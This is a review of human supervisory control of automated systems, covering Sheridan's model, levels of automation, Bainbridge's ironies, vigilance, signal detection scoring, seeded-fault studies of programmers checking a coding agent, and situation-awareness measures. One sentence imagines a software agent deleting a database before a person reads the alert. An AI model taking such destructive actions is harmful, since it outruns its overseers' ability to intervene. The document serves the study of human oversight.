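# Human roles and performance measures for highly autonomous systems

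## The supervisory-control model and what it assumes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, while the system does the detailed control. Airline pilots who program a flight computer work this way, as do the crews of nuclear power plants. Since the 1960s, engineers and psychologists who study people at work have used this as the standard account of what someone in charge of an automated machine does. The account now has to cover robotaxis, drone fleets, uncrewed ships and software agents, which run for long stretches with nobody watching, sometimes with one person responsible for dozens of them. How to measure that person's performance depends on how the job is defined. For instance, a test of how quickly someone notices a fault makes sense only if noticing faults is part of the job.

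### Origins in remote handling

The model came out of a problem in space flight, the delay in radio signals. By the 1950s, operators outside shielded cells were handling radioactive material with mechanical arms that copied their hand movements. At such short distances, an operator sees each movement as it happens. But a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator on Earth steering an arm there sees and corrects every error late, and the corrections can add up to new errors. One safe but slow way to cope is to make a small move, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up. Laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965, as the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, and the lunar lander Surveyor demonstrated it on a real mission.

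William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed moving part of the control to the remote site, where a computer-controlled unit would make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. The fast cycle of sensing and correcting then runs there without delay, and the distance only limits how quickly the person can give orders and learn the results. According to Sheridan, the arrangement also had advantages where there was no delay, because some jobs (avoiding a collision, not dropping an object) need quicker reactions than a distant person can provide.

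The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out the analogy in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, and credit it to the 1967 paper. A supervisor gives general directives, which staff turn into detailed actions. The staff gather details about the results and summarize them for the supervisor. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. The same exchange can take place between a person and a machine, with a computer in place of the staff.

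In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop. It repeatedly measures the process through its own sensors, compares the result with what the supervisor asked for, and corrects the difference through its own motors or valves, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense, which includes computers that only condense data into a display or expand a command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. The two can look alike to the supervisor, since everything passes through the computer in both cases. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. In more elaborate systems, one computer exchanges information with the person and directs several simpler computers that each run part of the task, so one supervisor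 can oversee many controllers.

Delegating to a machine depends on trust, as delegating to staff does. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. Operators who distrust it spend time checking low-level functions, and if they distrust it enough, they prefer to do the task themselves. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work from 1982 in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

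### The five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A nuclear power plant can illustrate all of them.

Before a start-up, the crew plans what power level to reach, which parts of the process to leave to the automatic controllers, and when to shut down. Teaching (Sheridan and Hennessy call it "instructing") means putting that plan into the computer, for example by entering set points, the target values of pressure or water level that the controllers hold. Once the plant is running, the crew monitors it by dividing attention among the displays, checking that the automatic operation is satisfactory, and occasionally adjusting a set point while the controllers keep operating.

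Intervening is a larger step because the crew interrupts the automatic control loop. It may intervene to stop one task and start another, to handle an emergency by hand, or to take equipment out of service for repair. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that in extreme abnormalities, safeguards such as high-pressure coolant injection start electronically and the crew takes the follow-up actions, while the crew manages less threatening failures entirely on its own. In 1984, the prevailing belief was that people were far better than any computer at finding the best course of action in nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria a computer would need.

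In learning, the crew applies its experience to the next plan. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, describes learning as building a better mental model of how the process responds, which lets the operator make predictions about situations that have not yet come up.

Sheridan arranged these functions in three nested loops. In the innermost loop, monitoring leads to more monitoring at very short intervals. In the middle loop, intervention usually leads back to teaching, because the machine then needs new instructions. The outermost loop, from learning back to planning, takes the longest. A reaction-time test therefore measures some of the performance in the innermost loop but almost none in the outermost, where the effects of a poor plan may take months to appear.

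Sheridan's short note *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because an operator can notice that something is wrong without knowing what. Sheridan also doubts that any single model of supervision will do, and compares building one to modelling "management".

### Levels and stages of automation

Most real systems lie between fully manual and fully automatic, though laypeople tend to think of a machine as one or the other. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and arms, offered a ten-level scale for this range. The table condenses the version that Hawley and colleagues adapted from a 1992 book by Sheridan.

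| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, a few of them, or one; the person chooses and acts |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time |
| 7–9 | The computer acts and then reports: always, only when asked, or only when its own program calls for it |
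| 10 | The computer acts alone and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because a person's inattention keeps the machine waiting at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

A single number hides a good deal, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages and gave each its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system may be almost fully automatic in gathering data and entirely manual in deciding. In choosing the levels, they argued, designers should consider how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and what it does to the operator's awareness, workload and skill. They held that active human participation could be worth having even at some cost to the performance that a fully automatic design might reach in theory. (Researchers who prefer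 to treat person and machine as a team object to levels as such.)

The Patriot air-defence missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, shows how the two schemes differ. In its semi-automatic mode, the operator authorises each engagement, which corresponds to level 5. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring. This mode corresponds to level 6 if the operator has time to stop a launch, but in practice it is closer to level 7 when the target approaches too fast for that.

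In the four-stage model, acquisition, analysis and action are highly automated in both modes. The radar finds and tracks objects, and software classifies each track, for instance as an aircraft or a missile. Only the deciding stage changes much when the crew switches modes. Patriot also fired on friendly forces, and Hawley and colleagues attribute those engagements to misclassified tracks, an error of analysis. A crew in semi-automatic mode would make the final decision, but would start from the same wrong classification. The ten-level scale reflects the change of mode but not this weakness in the analysis stage.

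A person and a computer can share control or trade it. They share control when each handles a different part of the task at the same time, as when a driver steers and cruise control holds the speed. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, as when a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode. The difficult question is when, and in what condition, the crew can take control back.

### Situation awareness, workload and the loop

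Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it, means perceiving the elements in a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. For a Patriot operator, that would mean seeing a new track on the display, understanding that it is a friendly aircraft returning to base, and foreseeing that it will soon cross an area where the battery is engaging missiles. An operator may fail at only one of these, for example by reading every symbol correctly but misjudging what comes next.

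Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task demands. Lower workload can free attention and so improve awareness, but an operator with nothing to do may stop following what the machine is doing. Workload and awareness therefore need separate measures.

The loop terms cause more confusion because some describe authority and another describes a state of mind. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without that person's decision, as at level 5, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as at level 6. In the study of human performance, "out of the loop" means that the person has lost track of an automated task and is slow or unable to take it over. A person whose decision is required can still be out of the loop in this sense, for example if they approve every suggestion without following the situation.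 *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study using a dynamic control task, presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce such problems.

### What the model takes for granted

Someone can carry out the five functions only under certain conditions, and these conditions have mostly stayed tacit:

- The person watches continuously, or at least often enough to catch a fault while it still matters.
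- The person understands the machine well enough to tell normal behaviour from abnormal.
- There is time to act between noticing a problem and suffering its consequences.
- The person handles few machines.
- The person can do the task by hand if the automation fails.

The model's early proponents had reservations about some of these assumptions. Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, accepted that nobody can be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and regarded fanning out control from one supervisor to many controllers as a proven principle. To compensate for the supervisor's limits, they wanted systems designed to give exactly the information a decision requires, in the most understandable form, to draw attention to failures, and to suggest courses of action or set out their likely results. Hawley and colleagues doubted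 that operators without a coherent set of tasks in normal running could function as a manual backup in an emergency. Lisanne Bainbridge had already counted this difficulty among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

A highly autonomous system completes whole tasks and handles most disturbances without moment-to-moment human input. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside constraints, which for a robot usually means freedom from human input during a task. A machine may have either kind of autonomy in some tasks or settings but not in others. For example, a robot may be able to navigate by itself only in an office.

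The supervisory-control model assumes that an operator watches continuously and oversees only a few machines. Both assumptions are harder to maintain as machines become more self-sufficient. The longer a machine runs without needing help, the less there is to see and the harder it is to justify paying someone to watch. If each vehicle seldom needs help, one operator can also be assigned to twenty of them.

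Self-directedness affects how well the supervisor can understand the system. If a system chooses its own subgoals and methods, the supervisor's planning and teaching shrink to stating a goal, and there is no agreed sequence of steps to check the machine's actions against. As late as 2005, Hawley and colleagues could treat problem-solving in unfamiliar situations as the operator's job alone, more or less by definition, but software agents now do a good deal of it.

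Speed separately reduces the time a supervisor has to act. A missile defence system can complete an engagement, or a software agent can delete a database, before a person has read the first alert. The assumption that a supervisor can take over manually is harder to defend when the machine works where no person is present, or at a scale no person could match. An uncrewed ship may have nobody aboard to take the helm. A supervisor may be able to redo an agent's hour of programming by hand, but this is of little use as a fallback if it takes three weeks.

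## Monitoring a system that rarely fails

Before supervisors can take over from a machine, they have to notice that something is wrong. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s that people are bad at this, and that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Laboratory experiments mostly support both claims. The few studies of professional crews in realistic control rooms have given different results, and researchers still disagree about why.

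### Why monitoring decays

Monitoring is difficult partly because attention fades. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand. They missed more of the jumps as the session went on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an automatic alarm is needed. But then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work properly for months will not be checking it. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can copy down a reading without taking it in.

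Complacency, the habit of checking less because a machine has a good record, can set in without any loss of alertness. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much scrutiny. One had examined the output closely at first and stopped after seeing that it was good. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some knew they were doing this. Others realised it only when something went visibly wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. (Fatigue from approving an agent's requests all day is a separate problem.)

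Complacency can be a sensible use of time when faults are rare, although the word suggests a defect of character. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty and each check takes a minute. Someone who checks every action and catches four in five faults will spend about 21 hours for each fault found. If only one action in 10,000 is faulty, that rises to 208 hours, or more than five working weeks. Rarity also deprives the monitor of feedback. If a fault has no visible effect, the monitor cannot tell missing it from having nothing to find, and so has no reason to change.

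Loss of skill causes harm later, when the person has noticed a fault and has to act. Bainbridge described how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. The operator will also likely have to take unusual actions, since something is already wrong with the plant, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

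Operators also lose their knowledge of the process without practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on human-automation interaction to see what they imply about office work. They expect that office staff will similarly come to rely on the system, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle to respond when the technology fails.

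Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to prepare this way and must make the first decisions with very little information.

### Bainbridge's argument

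Bainbridge used these observations to criticise how engineers divide up work. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties with little support for any of them. The main ones are monitoring and taking over. Both depend on attention, current knowledge and practised skill, which the operator used to keep up by running the plant.

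Monitoring is also difficult because a person has to check the work of an automatic controller that was installed to do the job better than a person. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person could and take more variables into account, so nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. At best, the monitor can judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what the monitor should base even that judgement on.

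Some obvious remedies have their own problems. Alarms help, but too many flashing lights confuse people. A display can show the target value beside the actual one, but operators will not watch it if the computer almost never fails. Simulator practice can maintain manual skills, but it cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, but recognised that some managers would find the idea laughable.

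The paper also recommends that the machine shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, those that seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

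Bainbridge wrote about continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Not all of the argument applies to a programmer who reviews code that a software agent has finished. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, because the programmer is not watching a quiet display and can usually take as long as they like. Complacency and loss of skill are still risks. One of the 12 AI users in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said their coding was getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

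### Laboratory evidence

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that draws recommendations from stored rules, and had varying amounts of control over the outcome. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

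Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each design by its degree of automation, which rises as automation extends to later stages of a task (from gathering information towards acting) or reaches a higher level within a stage. They included only experiments that varied this degree and measured performance on the automated task, as well as either situation awareness before a failure or performance after an unexpected one.

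With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had less workload, but they had less situation awareness and their performance dropped more when the automation failed. Christopher Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. For instance, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but do worse if the aid makes an error.

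Endsley's review of research on autonomous systems, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), takes the point further. According to her "automation conundrum", making a system more autonomous and reliable lowers its operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over manually when needed.

Better automation can make the whole system safer even when it makes the operator less attentive. Suppose that an improvement cuts the fault rate from one in 1,000 actions to one in 10,000, while the operator goes from missing 20% of the faults to missing 60%. Undetected faults still fall from 2 per 10,000 actions to 0.6. The loss of attention becomes a serious problem when a designer counts on the operator to catch as large a share of faults as before, or when the remaining faults are much more harmful than the ones the improvement removed.

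### Nuclear control rooms

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect came from non-professionals performing simple tasks. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that it would hold for professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four experiments in nuclear plant simulators.

In one study from 2009, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators helped when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so they seemed likely to fall out of the loop. The researchers searched the performance records, ratings, videos and interviews for signs of this, and process experts narrowed these down to 17 probable cases. After the experts analysed those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded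 that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

The oldest experiment, from 1998, raised doubts about the idea of a level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the experts' classification of six realistic scenarios by counting and timing the activity of automatic devices, with and without the operators' manual work. They could get almost any classification, depending on which index they chose. In a third experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

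The experiment that started the argument had neither of those weaknesses. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which models a complete plant. The crews worked through procedures for the pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Workload and performance in handling the failure did not change measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about extending predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

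Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment could not support such a conclusion. Their most basic objection was that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the computerised procedures kept working. It would not be surprising if a working aid helped crews manage a broken valve, or at least did no harm. A test of the lumberjack effect needs an aid that breaks down or recommends a wrong step. It also needs a comparison with routine performance, which the experiment did not measure.

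Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators answered a questionnaire about how important various plant parameters had been. Someone can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so Wickens and colleagues would have preferred questions about current values, as in other probes of situation awareness. They pointed out that the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems got worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Finally, with only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real difference in performance.

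Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last point by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They also make a reasonable case, using three aviation safety events in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. An autopilot that works exactly as designed on data from a broken sensor can endanger an aircraft, and it matters little to the crew which component was at fault. But the valve experiment does not settle what happens when the automation misleads its operators, which is the case that matters most for monitoring. The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first one they were probably less surprised than they would be in a real plant.

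The increase in awareness may still be real. Automating a procedure frees attention, which a professional crew with no competing task may spend on the rest of the plant, though someone with a second job to do or a phone may not. Research on drivers is also divided. Some studies show a marked increase in glances away from the road when partial automation is on, while others do not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*). The laboratory results are good reason to expect worse monitoring as automation increases, but they don't reliably predict how much worse it will be for a particular crew. An operator of such a system would have to measure that directly.

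### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can miss a fault or report one that is not there. Counting only the faults a monitor catches is misleading, because anyone can catch them all by reporting everything. Signal detection theory therefore uses both kinds of error to measure performance.

The theory assumes that every action gives the monitor some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty actions look worse on average, but the impressions vary, and a sound action sometimes looks worse than a faulty one. If we plot the impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for sound actions and one for faulty ones, the curves overlap. The monitor reports a fault whenever the impression passes some threshold. The hit rate H is the share of faulty actions that the monitor reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound actions that they report. Two measures follow:

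d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the monitor can tell faulty actions from sound ones. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive when the monitor is reluctant to report a fault and negative when they report faults readily.

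Take a person who oversees a system with one fault per 1,000 actions, catches 80% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound actions. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which makes d' about 2.5 and c about 0.4. Most people would call this good monitoring. Over 100,000 actions it produces the following:

| | Reports a fault | Reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty action | 80 | 20 | 100 |
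| Sound action | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 reports, under 2%, are correct. Whoever investigates them will go through about 62 false alarms for each true one, and may well stop taking the reports seriously. The high share of false alarms has little to do with the monitor's ability, because when sound actions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

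A monitor who is asked to be more selective will miss many more faults. If they raise their threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.08%, with d' unchanged, about a quarter of their reports are now real, but they catch only about a quarter of the faults. To keep catching 80% at that false-alarm rate, they would need a d' of about 4. Urging people to concentrate is unlikely to produce that, but better displays, better tests or a second automatic check might.

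The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they were equally bad, a monitor with this sensitivity would do best to report only about 6% of the faults, because almost everything that looks suspicious is fine. The threshold in the example makes sense if a miss is roughly 370 times as bad as a false alarm. An employer who wants people to report more therefore has to keep the consequences of false alarms small for the person who raises them. Someone who is reprimanded for every unnecessary stop will want more evidence before reporting, regardless of the instructions in the safety manual.

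The two measures also help diagnose the vigilance decrement. Suppose a monitor's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% during a shift. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d' has dropped from 2.5 to 1.9, so the person is getting worse at seeing the difference and probably needs a break or a better display. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to about 1.3%, d' is unchanged and only the threshold has moved. The person can still see the faults but has become less willing to report them, perhaps because there have been so few.

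Rare faults provide too little data to estimate either measure reliably. It takes about 10,000 actions to accumulate ten faults, and a monitor who catches eight of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An employer may also never find out about the faults that everybody missed. When someone watches a continuous process instead of a series of actions, there is no natural count of occasions when nothing was wrong. The analyst has to choose a time window, and the false-alarm rate and d' depend partly on that choice.

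### Seeded faults

Researchers or employers can solve some of these problems by seeding faults, which means planting errors to see whether people notice them. They don't have to wait months for a fault to occur naturally, and they know exactly where each one is, so they can count misses as well as detections. Researchers can also give the same fault to many people, or give one person different kinds of faults.

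The main weakness is that planting faults changes how often they occur. People look harder when they expect to find faults, so a test in which every third item is faulty will probably overstate the share of faults they would catch in a system that fails once in 1,000 actions. Planting faults at the natural rate avoids this, but yields so few that the employer has to pool results across many people and months, which gives a reasonable estimate for a team but a very poor one for any individual. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and they can only include faults that someone has thought of.

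People often propose to counter poor vigilance by artificially increasing the number of events, but Bainbridge warned that if this makes the computer appear to fail more often, operators will stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. An employer can reduce the risk of losing operators' trust by telling staff that some faults are tests and revealing each one afterwards, though knowing about the tests will make staff somewhat more alert.

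### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues used seeded faults to study 36 people overseeing a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and most described themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each did six short tasks for an imaginary business, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect, in an order that varied between participants.

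Every solution had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it over. Solutions with visible defects failed these checks, with a comment that exposed the problem, while those with silent defects passed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, edit it, run their own examples or question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

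In the billing task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In a scheduling task, the code was supposed to merge only overlapping classes, but it also merged back-to-back classes because one comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

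Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They resolved 75% in the billing task but only 8% in the scheduling task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The rate rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

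In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks on the code. But in 23 cases the extra effort was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In 40, participants examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and 35 of these efforts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and misread the evidence on the screen in the other five. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 35, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

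Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight separately and found that they often diverged. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the work, which the study measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code, rereading requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

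Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had resolved a silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to resolve one. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they resolved the defect and 4.1 when they did not. Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence significantly more accurate in the second. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may make people feel thorough.

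Time on task distinguished the two outcomes much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so a long session is partly a result of finding a defect as well as a cause. Participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing on resolved tasks (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. A manager would therefore be wrong to take constant keyboard activity as a sign of careful review.

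The gaze and heart measures were poor indicators of whether participants resolved a defect. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and at first their eyes seemed to move less on tasks where they resolved the defect. Most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures, and the rate of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) showed the opposite pattern. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Heart and breathing data from a watch did not reliably differ between resolved and unresolved defects, or between correct and defective code. Physical arousal mainly declined during the session, probably because people were settling in. The researchers summarised these signals over whole tasks, so they may have missed brief changes.

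The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Overall, participants caught about four in ten silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible one. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to make people complacent again, though Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the effect suggestive. Only six people were in the group with the correct task in between, and the order of tasks varied along with their difficulty, although the difference survived a statistical adjustment for this.

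The success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants recognised defects more often, though they were no more likely to make additional checks. Some told the interviewers that their first-round results had made them suspect a trap. Practice with the tasks may also account for some of the gain.

The overall 39% may be too high or too low for ordinary programming. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective, far more than a useful agent would produce, which should have kept people on their guard. But the work had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. The tasks were short, and the researchers controlled the agent's errors, so the results may not carry over to large projects or to the mistakes that current agents make on their own. The study also scored the defects that people resolved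 but gave no matching rate of false alarms on correct code. Without that rate, readers cannot calculate d' or c, or tell how many of the misses came from people who could not see the defect and how many from people who had a doubt and let it pass.

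## Measuring situation awareness and readiness to take over

Someone who has noticed a fault still has to understand the situation before they can respond usefully. Researchers test this by asking people what they perceive, understand and expect, which measures situation awareness, or by making the automation hand over control and recording what people do. Both methods were developed for pilots, drivers and others who follow one system more or less continuously. They need considerable changes for someone who supervises twenty vehicles, or who is alerted to a vehicle only when it gets stuck.

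### Three ways to measure awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air traffic controller might have to give an aircraft's altitude (perception), say which two aircraft are on conflicting courses (comprehension), and name the next aircraft to leave the sector (projection). The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record or with experts' answers, and calculates the share of correct answers for each question or for each of the three levels of awareness.

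*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects the published rules for freezing a trial to ask participants questions. Participants need three to five practice trials first. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the trial, and each scenario should have two or three freezes, at random times three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should not add up scores across levels of situation awareness.

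The quality of a SAGAT measurement depends on its questions. Researchers derive them from an analysis of the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. This leaves a lot to judgement, so two teams could test the same crew with different questions and get different results. Critics have also objected since the 1990s that a freeze may change the awareness it is meant to measure, because operators can infer from the questions what the researcher thinks is important. SAGAT also cannot be used in real traffic, because researchers cannot freeze the traffic to ask questions.

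The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays on. It is based on the idea that operators need not memorise what a screen shows them, and that knowing where to look is part of being aware. The researcher, who may pose as a colleague, announces a question. The operator accepts it when ready and then answers, looking things up if necessary. The researcher scores accuracy and the time from question to answer. In the usual version, the time taken to accept the question serves as a separate sign of workload.

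If operators can postpone a question, however, they will tend to answer in quiet moments, so the researcher learns least about the busy ones, when awareness may well be worst. A slow answer can also mean that the operator was occupied with something else. A question such as "Is vehicle 7 moving?" may also alert the operator to a problem they had missed.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) simply asks people to rate themselves afterwards. In the full version they give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four the supply of attention (such as alertness and spare capacity), and three the person's understanding (such as the quality of the information). The researcher adds up each group and calculates

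SA = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding, D is demand and S is supply. The result can range from −14 to 46.

Because the SART formula subtracts demand, the score partly measures how hard the work was. For example, an operator on a quiet shift might report a demand of 5, a supply of 18 and an understanding of 13, which gives a score of 26. On a busy shift, the same operator might report a demand of 17, a supply of 20 and an understanding of 16, which gives a score of 19. The operator's awareness score is seven points lower on the busy shift, even though they reported understanding it better.

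### How valid the measures are

Most of the evidence for SAGAT comes from its inventor. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies. One main test was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference the researchers expected, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT scored 94%, SPAM 64%, and other real-time questions 73%. The SAGAT figure covers only the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. Moens and colleagues report that it was 85.5% across all 152 relevant studies.

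Endsley also found that SAGAT was less disruptive than SPAM, even though SAGAT stops the task. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any. SAGAT scores also did not seem to depend on working memory, a common concern because the method blanks the screens. The two methods predicted performance about equally well.

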